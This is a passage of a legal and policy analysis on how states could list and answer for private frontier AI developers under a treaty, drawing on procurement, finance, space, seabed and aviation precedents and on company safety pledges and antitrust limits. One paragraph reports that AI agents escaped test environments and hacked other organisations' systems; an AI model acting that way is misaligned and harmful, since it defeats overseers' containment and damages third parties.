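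A list of names makes the choice easier. With Tarn and Osprey already listed, a threshold of 10^24 would add to their paperwork but place no obligations on a start-up. The seventh part could keep a higher threshold for companies that Arvania has not listed. The GPA already sets different thresholds for different groups of buyers, so this would be a small change to its design. Sacks's objection would then apply only to the higher threshold.

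The choice of threshold also determines which countries have a developer to list. Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada as having no frontier developer, because outside estimates put Mistral's and Cohere's models below 10^26 operations. With a lower threshold, either country might join with a company on the list.

### Capability, spending and revenue

Governments ultimately care about capability, and Anthropic's framework suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. But a developer can measure capability only after there is a model to test, and the result depends on who chooses the tests and how much effort they put into testing. Capability is therefore better suited to adding a company to the list, or tightening its obligations, than to deciding which training runs it must report in advance.

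Pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training, could offer an earlier but incomplete measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts.

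Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so the figures can't be compared between companies. A limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic thinks may be riskier.

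Spending and revenue thresholds apply to the company rather than the model. Anthropic's framework would cover a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 operations and has either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. Governments can usually check revenue and spending against company accounts, and the thresholds would exclude most start-ups.

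Revenue is a weaker measure than spending, because a company can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without a product. A spending test would be more likely to cover such a company, but a conglomerate can record its AI costs under other headings, and a billion dollars buys more research in some countries than in others. A state could also keep its developer's spending low by giving it free computing power.

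Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a different kind of account, in which each company would record all the computing time it uses and sort it by purpose. In their example, research to improve capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute normally and 20% when the company is deliberately slowing down. The parties could use each company's annual total for such research to decide whom to list in a schedule. Splitting a run would not reduce the total, but the parties would have to agree on which research improves capabilities, and companies would have to reveal much more about their work.

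The specimen would probably work best if it used compute to decide which runs to report, and both compute and spending to decide when to presume that an unlisted company is covered. If tests of finished models pointed to companies that both measures had missed, the parties would have a reason to add them.

### Companies that object to being named

A ministry has little reason to object to being listed in a GPA annex, but a company may see being on an AI list as a burden that its rivals avoid, and it can challenge the listing in court. Financial regulators have the longest experience of naming individual firms in this way.

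Every year the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a list of about 30 banks whose failure would threaten the world's financial system. The list is based mainly on a formula. Regulators take a sample of large banks and measure each bank's share of the sample's total in five categories, including size and cross-border business. A bank whose average share is at least 1.3% goes on the list, and supervisors can use their judgement to add others. The Board has no power to bind the banks, so national regulators use their own laws to require the listed banks to hold extra capital.

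An AI agreement could borrow both the division of labour and the relative score. A score based on a developer's share of all large developers' compute or spending would stay meaningful as the industry grew, so no one would need to revise a threshold. But a company could fall off the list because its rivals had grown faster, even though its own models were as dangerous as before.

The United States tried a more discretionary approach with financial companies other than banks. In 2014 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, designated the insurer MetLife for stricter supervision. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled the designation. The judge found that the Council had departed from its own guidance, without explanation, by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into difficulty. The judge also found that the Council had refused to consider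 what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018. By the end of that year the Council had also released the three other companies it had designated in this way.

The EU's Digital Markets Act relies more on numbers. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it exceeds certain levels of turnover or market value and has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The company must report that it has reached these levels and, if it objects to the label, must show why it should not count. In September 2023 the European Commission designated six companies. It accepted arguments that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser should stay outside the rules despite their size. In July 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, lost a court case in which it argued that it was a challenger to the established platforms and not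 a gatekeeper.

The cases suggest that a government should publish its criteria before naming any company, follow them, and give the company a chance to reply. When listing an American developer, the government would also be wise to record what the listing would cost and why the benefit justified it. Because the cases come from different legal systems, they do not prove that courts uphold numerical presumptions and reject discretionary judgements.

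Developers may ask for more protection than that. Hashim notes that under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim thinks this would make dangerous models harder to stop. If a listed company could get similar court review of its listing, its government might lose the case after other governments had already relied on the listing.

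MetLife's victory affected only American regulation, but a similar ruling about Tarn would leave Arvania with an obligation to other governments that its own court had forbidden it to meet. The schedule could let Arvania suspend the entry for a fixed period, say six months, while it corrected its procedure or changed its law. During that time the other parties could suspend comparable commitments, which would give Arvania a reason to act quickly.

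## How a state could answer for a private developer

A government that lists a developer promises other governments that the company will behave in a certain way. Parties to the GPA make similar promises about their ministries. Article XXII:4 of the WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (2012) requires each party to ensure that its laws and "the rules, procedures and practices applied by its procuring entities" conform to the agreement by the day it takes effect for that party.

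Suppose Arvania joined the GPA and listed its education ministry. Arvania would pass a procurement law, the ministry would rewrite its purchasing manual, and officials who ignored the manual could face discipline. Under Article XVIII, a foreign bidder who thought the ministry had broken the rules could complain to an independent authority in Arvania. The government would not need the ministry's consent for any of this.

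Arvania could pass a law for Tarn too, but it would not control the company as it controls a ministry. There would also be no equivalent of the disappointed bidder, who has money at stake and therefore a reason to report a breach.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

States are not normally responsible for what private companies do. The rules are usually taken from the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles written by a UN body of legal experts. International courts often rely on the articles, although they are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and three of the articles determine when a company's conduct is attributable to a state.

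Article 4 treats everything done by a state's organs, including its courts and regional governments, as an act of the state. Canada's reply that provinces control their own purchasing would therefore not excuse a breach of an obligation that covered Ontario. Article 5 adds the acts of bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are exercising it. A railway company with its own police force acts for the state when it arrests a passenger, but not when it sells a ticket. Article 8 adds the acts of anyone acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

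Tarn's ordinary training runs fit none of these. Article 8 would cover a run that Arvania's defence ministry had ordered, but financial support alone would not be enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that funding and supplying the Nicaraguan contras did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. For that, it would have needed effective control of the particular operations. Arvania could therefore subsidise Tarn's data centres, and even buy most of its services, without making Tarn's training runs acts of the state.

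Owning the company would not make a state responsible for it either, since a state-owned company's commercial conduct is not normally attributed to the state. The same problem arises in Annex 3 of the GPA, where Japan lists the partly private telephone company NTT. Japan might not be responsible for NTT's purchases under the general rules of state responsibility, but it has promised the other parties that its listed bodies' practices will conform to the agreement, and it is responsible for keeping that promise. An AI agreement could use the same method, since states are free to make specific promises like this. Its negotiators would have to decide how much each government was promising.

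Under a duty of result, Arvania would promise that no listed developer starts a large training run without giving notice. If Tarn hid a run, Arvania would be in breach however careful it had been. Under a duty of due diligence, Arvania would promise to do what a competent government reasonably can, such as inspecting developers and punishing violators. If Tarn deceived the inspectors anyway, Arvania would not be in breach. International law already imposes a duty of due diligence on states that host embassies. A host state is not responsible for the actions of private citizens who seize an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take reasonable steps to protect the building or recover it.

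Governments would be reluctant to accept a duty of result for companies they do not run, even though compliance is easier to judge than under a duty of due diligence. They would accept due diligence more readily, but the other parties would then have to assess the quality of Arvania's inspections. If Tarn had secretly trained a dangerous model, Arvania's efforts to prevent it would do little to reassure them.

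### Spacecraft: authorisation and supervision

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 comes closest to treating a company's conduct as the state's own. Von der Dunk recounts in *The Origins of Authorisation* (2011) that the Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space, while the United States wanted to allow them. They compromised by allowing private activity on condition that some state was responsible for it.

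Article VI makes each state responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. The state must ensure that these activities conform to the treaty, and the "appropriate" state must authorise private activities and continue to supervise them. A company that wants to operate a satellite therefore applies to its government for a licence, and the government attaches conditions and supervises the company while the satellite is in orbit. If the company still breaks the treaty, the state is directly responsible on von der Dunk's reading, however careful the state was.

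An AI agreement could copy this almost word for word, but it would need better definitions. Lawyers have read "national activities" in at least three ways:

- activities of the state's own citizens and companies;
- activities involving a spacecraft that the state helped to launch;
- activities over which the state has jurisdiction, because of where they take place, who conducts them or where the spacecraft is registered.

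The third reading is the most sensible, because it makes states responsible for what they have the legal power to control. But several states can have jurisdiction over the same satellite, and the treaty does not specify which one is "appropriate". Von der Dunk notes that governments that have passed licensing laws have simply treated themselves as the appropriate state, and their laws differ widely in scope.

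The treaty's rules on damage create a different problem, because a state can remain liable for an object it no longer controls. Article VII makes a state liable if it launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, and that liability never ends. If a foreign company buys a satellite already in orbit, the original launching states remain liable for damage the satellite causes. An AI agreement that made the country of training permanently responsible for a model would create the same problem whenever a developer sold the model or moved its parameters abroad.

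Even a clear treaty obligation may not give a government power over its companies. Montgomery, in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, argues that American agencies cannot rely on Article VI to block ventures such as asteroid mining or satellite servicing. On this view, the article binds the United States but does not regulate companies until Congress passes an implementing law. An AI developer could make the same argument, so a listing state would need its own law in place first.

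### Seabed mining: sponsorship and due diligence

The law on deep-seabed mining requires less of the state but defines its duties more precisely. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority manages the minerals beneath the high seas on behalf of humanity as a whole. A private company can apply to explore for them only if a state that has joined the convention sponsors its application. The company must be a national of that state or be effectively controlled by it or its nationals. If the company is a national of one state but is effectively controlled by another state or its nationals, both states must sponsor the application.

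The company then signs a contract with the Authority, which supervises the work, and the sponsoring state uses its own legal system to make the company comply. A state chooses whether to take responsibility for a company, as a government would choose whether to list a developer.

In 2010 Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, asked the Authority to seek a legal opinion on how much a sponsor might owe. Nauru had sponsored a commercial company, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) gave the opinion in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

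The chamber held that a sponsor's duty to "ensure" compliance is a duty of due diligence. The sponsor has "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost", but it need not guarantee that the company complies. It must pass laws and take administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate, and a private contract with the company alone is not enough. The standard can rise as knowledge improves, and riskier activities require more care. A sponsor also has to act on plausible signs of danger even when the scientific evidence is incomplete.

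A due diligence standard would suit AI. Inspections that counted as diligent in 2026 might not count as diligent in 2028, and the parties would not have to amend the agreement to raise the standard. A government also could not excuse inaction by pointing to expert disagreement about how dangerous the next model would be.

Sponsors also have what the chamber calls direct obligations, which they must meet whatever the company does. For example, they must assist the Authority and make sure that victims of pollution can seek compensation in their courts. Arvania could accept the same two kinds of obligation. It would have to achieve a specified result in anything its own officials do, such as passing on a notice within five days or issuing visas to evaluators, and exercise due diligence over Tarn's conduct. The other parties could then check much of Arvania's performance without judging how hard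 it had tried.

The rules on compensation would transfer less well. According to ITLOS, a sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its duties and damage occurred, and for a lapse in diligence the claimant must also prove that the lapse caused the damage. An AI agreement is meant to prevent irreparable damage, so it should treat a failure to inspect as a breach even if no damage has occurred.

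### Airlines: one state for each company

Under both treaties, several states may have to deal with one company. The aviation scheme CORSIA avoids this by assigning each airline to a single state. The scheme, run by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), requires airlines to measure the carbon dioxide from their international flights and offset part of it.

ICAO's *Annex 16 Environmental Protection Volume IV* (2023) contains the rules for assigning each flight to an airline and each airline to a state. The United Kingdom applies them through the *Air Navigation (Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation) Order 2021*. Officials work through three tests and stop at the first that gives an answer:

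1. Which state notified ICAO of the airline's designator, the three-letter code that identifies it?
2. If it has no designator, which state issued its air operator certificate, the licence to fly commercially?
3. If it has neither, where is its registered office?

Each government sends ICAO a list of its airlines, with the test it used for each one and the matching code or certificate number, according to ICAO's *Reporting on Aeroplane Operators*. ICAO combines the lists. ICAO's *CORSIA Aeroplane Operator to State Attributions* (December 2024) attributes WestJet to Canada by its designator, WJA, the business airline Execaire to Canada by its operator certificate, and TAG Aviation Asia to China by its place of registration. Governments can evidently maintain a long international list of private companies, most of which they do not own.

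Under *Part 2 Administration* (2021) of the British order, an airline can also move to another government's list if it gets a new designator, certificate or registered office. ICAO's rules delay the change of supervisor until the next three-year compliance period begins.

CORSIA had two advantages that an AI agreement would lack. First, most airlines already had a code or a certificate under aviation law, whereas AI developers have no international identifier. The parties would have to create one, perhaps a number that a developer must obtain from its listing state before its first large training run. Second, CORSIA's burden on airlines is fairly light, so they have less reason to dispute which state they are assigned to than a developer facing a delayed training run would.

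### Choosing the listing state

Merrin AI, another invented company, has its registered office in Belmora, where a law firm receives its post. Merrin's managers and researchers work in Arvania. It trains its models at a data centre in Corland, on chips it rents from an Arvanian cloud company.

| Test | Result for Merrin | What that government could do | How Merrin could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
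| Place of incorporation | Belmora | Fine or dissolve the company | Register a new company elsewhere |
| Headquarters | Arvania | Give orders to the managers, search the offices, prosecute | Move its senior staff |
| Training site | Corland | Enter the data centre or cut off its power | Rent computers in another country for the next run |
| Chip ownership | Arvania | Order the cloud company to stop serving Merrin | Rent from another owner or buy its own chips |

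Headquarters is the best main test of which state should answer for a developer. It identifies the government that can reach the people who make the decisions, and moving those people is usually slower than registering a new company or renting different computers. The agreement should define headquarters as the place where the people who approve training runs mostly work, because a company can list any address as its headquarters. Incorporation would be the second test, for companies whose managers are spread across several countries. The training site and the owner of the chips can change between runs, so they are better used to assign supporting duties.

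Suppose all three countries have joined and Merrin plans a run of 3 × 10^25 operations. Merrin notifies Arvania, which reviews the safety plan and informs the other parties. Corland admits the evaluators to the data centre. Arvania also makes sure the cloud company reports how much computing Merrin uses, so it can compare that figure with Merrin's own. Belmora keeps an accurate record of who owns Merrin and helps to collect any fines. The other parties take the matter up with Arvania if Merrin starts without giving notice, or with Corland if guards turn the evaluators away.

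Belmora might want to list Merrin as well, because a country with a developer on its schedule has more to offer in negotiations. Both listings could stand, as in Google DeepMind's case, provided that neither government assumes the other is doing the checking. When several states take part in a launch, space law requires them to decide jointly which of them will register the spacecraft. Arvania and Belmora could similarly have 30 days to agree on a lead government, and if they failed, the headquarters test would decide. Until a lead was chosen, both would answer for Merrin in full, and Merrin would have to follow the stricter set of conditions.

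A gap is harder to fix. If Arvania has not joined, the second test points to Belmora, which can put Merrin on its list but has only a law firm to inspect. Under seabed law, Merrin would also need the controlling state's sponsorship before it could start work. The AI agreement would have no authority like the one that controls access to the seabed, so it could not stop Merrin from training in Arvania. Belmora's entry should therefore state which obligations Belmora can enforce, so that it does not receive full credit for a company it cannot supervise. Corland could still apply its own rules to any training in its territory, but if Corland had not joined either, the listing would be worth very little.

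### When a company finds another state

NORI, the company whose sponsorship led to the 2011 opinion, later became part of The Metals Company, based in Vancouver, Canada. By 2025 the group held exploration contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, but the Seabed Authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining. In March 2025 The Metals Company announced it would seek permission from the United States instead. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and a 1980 US law lets its government license seabed mining by US companies.

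President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 to speed up such licences, and the group's American subsidiary applied within a week. The Authority's secretary-general said mining without its approval would violate international law, and in July its council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were keeping to their contracts. Nauru kept its sponsorship and signed a revised agreement with the company in mid-2025. In January 2026 the US agency that handles the licences began to accept a single application for exploration and commercial mining, which had been separate stages, and the company applied for both.

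The Metals Company needed only a subsidiary in a country willing to license it. Its head office and its chosen part of the ocean could stay the same. The 2011 chamber had anticipated part of this problem and generally held developing countries to the same standards as rich ones, so that companies would not shop for the weakest sponsor. But its reasoning applied only to parties to the convention, and the country that newly licensed the company was not a party.

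An AI developer would find it harder to move its operations, because it would need thousands of chips and a large supply of electricity in the new country, and many of its researchers might refuse to go. A move on paper would be as easy as it was for The Metals Company, which is another reason not to rely on the place of incorporation. If Merrin moved its headquarters from Arvania to another member, a handover rule like CORSIA's would keep Arvania responsible until the new government had listed the company and any training run already under way had finished.

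If Merrin moved to a country outside the agreement, Arvania could control only what stayed behind, such as the cloud company's chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes barring countries without a certified system for regulating frontier AI from importing advanced chips, which would make such a move less attractive. The threat of a ban would work against most countries, but not against one that made good enough chips itself or already had a large stock. The Metals Company's case suggests that the most tempting destination may be a powerful state, and powerful states have the best chance of obtaining chips anyway.

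### What governments can already do

In the EU, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

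These powers reach training only indirectly. Providers of the most capable models must assess risks that arise during development as well as use, so a company that plans to sell a model in Europe has to consider safety before the model is finished. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission's strongest sanction is to bar a model from the European market, which would not stop a training run in Texas and might not deter a company that planned to use the model only internally.

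That exemption may soon face its first big test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption protects such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If the lawyers are right, the Commission has even less power over training.

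The United States has acted faster by using export controls, which Congress designed for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The episode shows that a government can make a leading private developer comply quickly.

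Export controls apply to transfers, however, and a training run inside the United States may not involve one. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the country, so the government could force a company to take some of its researchers off a project. It could also deny chips to an American company's data centre abroad. Neither power is an order to stop training. The 2018 law behind these controls lists fulfilling international obligations as one of their purposes, which would help if an AI agreement restricted the transfer of finished models.

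The federal government briefly had a rule that applied to training itself. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and in September 2024 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* still treated this requirement as a foundation. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, so other governments could not have relied for long on a listing that depended on it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would give the government a firmer power to suspend development.

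China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a gap like the EU's. They apply to services for the public in China and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public. Chinese officials probably have informal ways to stop a company from training a model, but other governments would find those hard to verify.

A listing state would therefore need a law that covers training whether or not the company ever releases the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests starting with a duty to notify the government and moving in stages to risk assessments and then prior approval, which regulators already require for rocket launches and some biological experiments. Officials would also need the power to enter a developer's premises and to halt a run in progress. A developer that signed the agreement might be more willing to cooperate, but its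 signature would not give officials either power. Following Article XXII:4, Arvania should have its law in force by the day the agreement takes effect there, and the other parties should read that law before they accept Tarn's name on the schedule.

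## Developers as signatories in their own right

A law covering training could take years to pass, but a company can sign a document in a day. Leading developers have signed several since 2023, usually at a government's invitation. If those signatures reliably bound the companies, states might not need to take responsibility for what the companies do.

### What companies have signed

| Text | Signers | Promise about training | Consequence of a breach |
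|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, and four more later | Assess risks before and during training, as appropriate; do not develop a model whose risks exceed the company's own limit | None specified |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice, July 2025 | More than two dozen companies by August 2025 | Assess risks at set points in development; continue only if they are acceptable | No separate penalty, but the European Commission can fine breaches of the AI Act |
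| White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Six companies | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment; hire outside auditors | None announced |
| Paris declaration, 9 November 2026 | Governments and companies; official lists differ | Have the means to shut models down during training | None specified |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | No list of signatories | General caution at the frontier | None |

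On paper, the Seoul commitments come closest to a limit on training. The first 16 signers included the main American companies, Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia signed later, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Each company promised to publish a framework by February 2025 stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But each company sets its own level and judges for itself whether a model has reached it.

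The EU code is backed by the AI Act. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the last and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta declined to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Both companies must still obey the Act, and must show by other means that they meet the obligations covered by the chapters they did not sign.

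The Commission said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. That year is over, but the Act's exemption for work done before a model reaches the market still limits how far the Commission can enforce the code's commitments on training.

### The Paris declaration and its signers

Governments and developers both signed the Paris declaration, but some of its commitments apply to only one group. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down the models they control, including models still in training or used only by the company's own staff. A company could keep this promise by building an off switch and never using it. The declaration does not specify any danger that would require a shutdown, or give anyone outside the company the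 power to order one. Developers also do not promise to give notice of a training run, and they agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The policy makers promise less. They commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels and "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. They do not promise to pass a law on training or to make their own companies comply.

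In one stronger passage, all the signers commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, throughout a model's life and under those authorities' oversight. This commitment would come close to what a listing state needs if the standards existed. It is also unclear which national authority counts for Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose government did not sign.

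The official lists of signers differ. The list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The Dutch list, dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI, and all the civil society groups. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements. That explains the extra governments but not the missing company.

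The wording differs too. Unlike the Canadian text, the Dutch text includes "verification" among the areas where the signers want immediate results. A treaty would need a single authoritative text and list, as the GPA has in its schedules.

According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Of the nine companies on the Dutch list, only Cohere, Mistral and Synthesia have their headquarters in a country that also signed. The main attraction of company signatures is that a developer can make a promise that its government is unwilling to make.

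Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment in September. President Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

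It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting between King Charles and AI leaders in September. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to "participants" from companies including Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling the companies signatories, but Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories. The confusion may do little harm here, because the foundation did not intend the principles as regulation. In an agreement with obligations, it would be unclear which companies had promised to meet them.

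### Whether companies keep their pledges

The best evidence comes from eight earlier voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House, most of them in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little above half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

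Because the study used only public information, a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did something and did not disclose it. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. But other governments would face the same problem as the researchers, since they could not rely on a promise they had no way to check.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. Eight of the 20 signers had not published one. The paper scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best existing practices would have scored 52%. The criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score does not prove a breach. More important,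 the companies generally failed to specify what capabilities would make them pause development, so their promise not to develop a model that is too dangerous has little content.

Nobody has the job of deciding whether an alleged breach happened. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the model's safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments.

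### What a signature creates in law

A company does not become a party to a treaty by signing a declaration alongside governments. In 1933 Iran signed an oil concession with a British company, after the League of Nations had helped to settle a dispute between them. When Iran nationalised the industry in 1951, Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. In 1952 the International Court of Justice ruled that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company, which gave Britain no rights. By the same reasoning, Tarn's signature alone would not give other governments a claim against Arvania.

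A company's signature can create a contract, however. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, over 200 clothing companies signed a binding accord with trade unions. They agreed to have their suppliers' factories inspected and to make sure the owners could afford repairs. The unions later took two companies to arbitration and settled both cases, one of them for $2.3 million. The accord was enforceable because its duties were specific and the unions had both a reason to complain and a tribunal to hear their complaints. The Paris declaration has no similar means of enforcement, but an AI agreement could provide one by letting its secretariat, or any party, take a company to arbitration.

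Public promises can have legal effects even without a contract. American companies choose whether to join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, under which they receive personal data from Europe. But if a company certifies its compliance and then breaks the rules, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can sue it because the false claim is a deceptive practice. The FTC could try the same argument against an AI developer that broke a public promise. It would have trouble if the promise was as vague as supporting evaluation "where appropriate", or if the breach was a secret training run that made no difference to customers.

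Lawmakers can remove these doubts. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework may therefore have broken California law, even though the Seoul commitments remain voluntary. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation is very little for such companies, but a court can enforce it.

### When rivals agree to slow down

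Promises that companies make separately to a government raise few problems under competition law, but promises they make to each other can be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits to it.

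If OpenAI and Google agreed to warn each other about dangerous flaws, or to use the same safety test, a court would probably apply the rule of reason and might well approve. If they agreed that for a year neither would train a model using more than 10^26 operations, they would be limiting how good their products could become, and safety might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 a society of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that rivals cannot defend such a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

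EU law explicitly prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler had reported the cartel and was not fined. Companies that agreed to slow AI would have a much better motive, and the EU exempts agreements that contribute to technical progress, share the benefits fairly with consumers, restrict no more than necessary and leave enough competition. But companies have to judge for themselves whether they qualify. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that no European authority grants waivers, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

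Having developers as signatories became a practical problem in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company would not wait for an exemption, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

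On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites no internal documents and relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. According to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December.

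The companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had already said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

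Most of the competition experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many would welcome official guidance. The Justice Department can already review a proposed agreement and state whether it intends to challenge it. Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably right for shared tests and warnings, but a joint limit on training is much harder to fit within that law.

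Government involvement protects companies from antitrust liability only if it has a legal basis. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to raise prices, even if federal officials had known about and approved it, as they claimed, because Congress had not authorised it. The EU's courts similarly excuse anticompetitive conduct if a law leaves companies no choice, but not if a government merely encourages it. If Congress required every developer to stop at a certain threshold, each company would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

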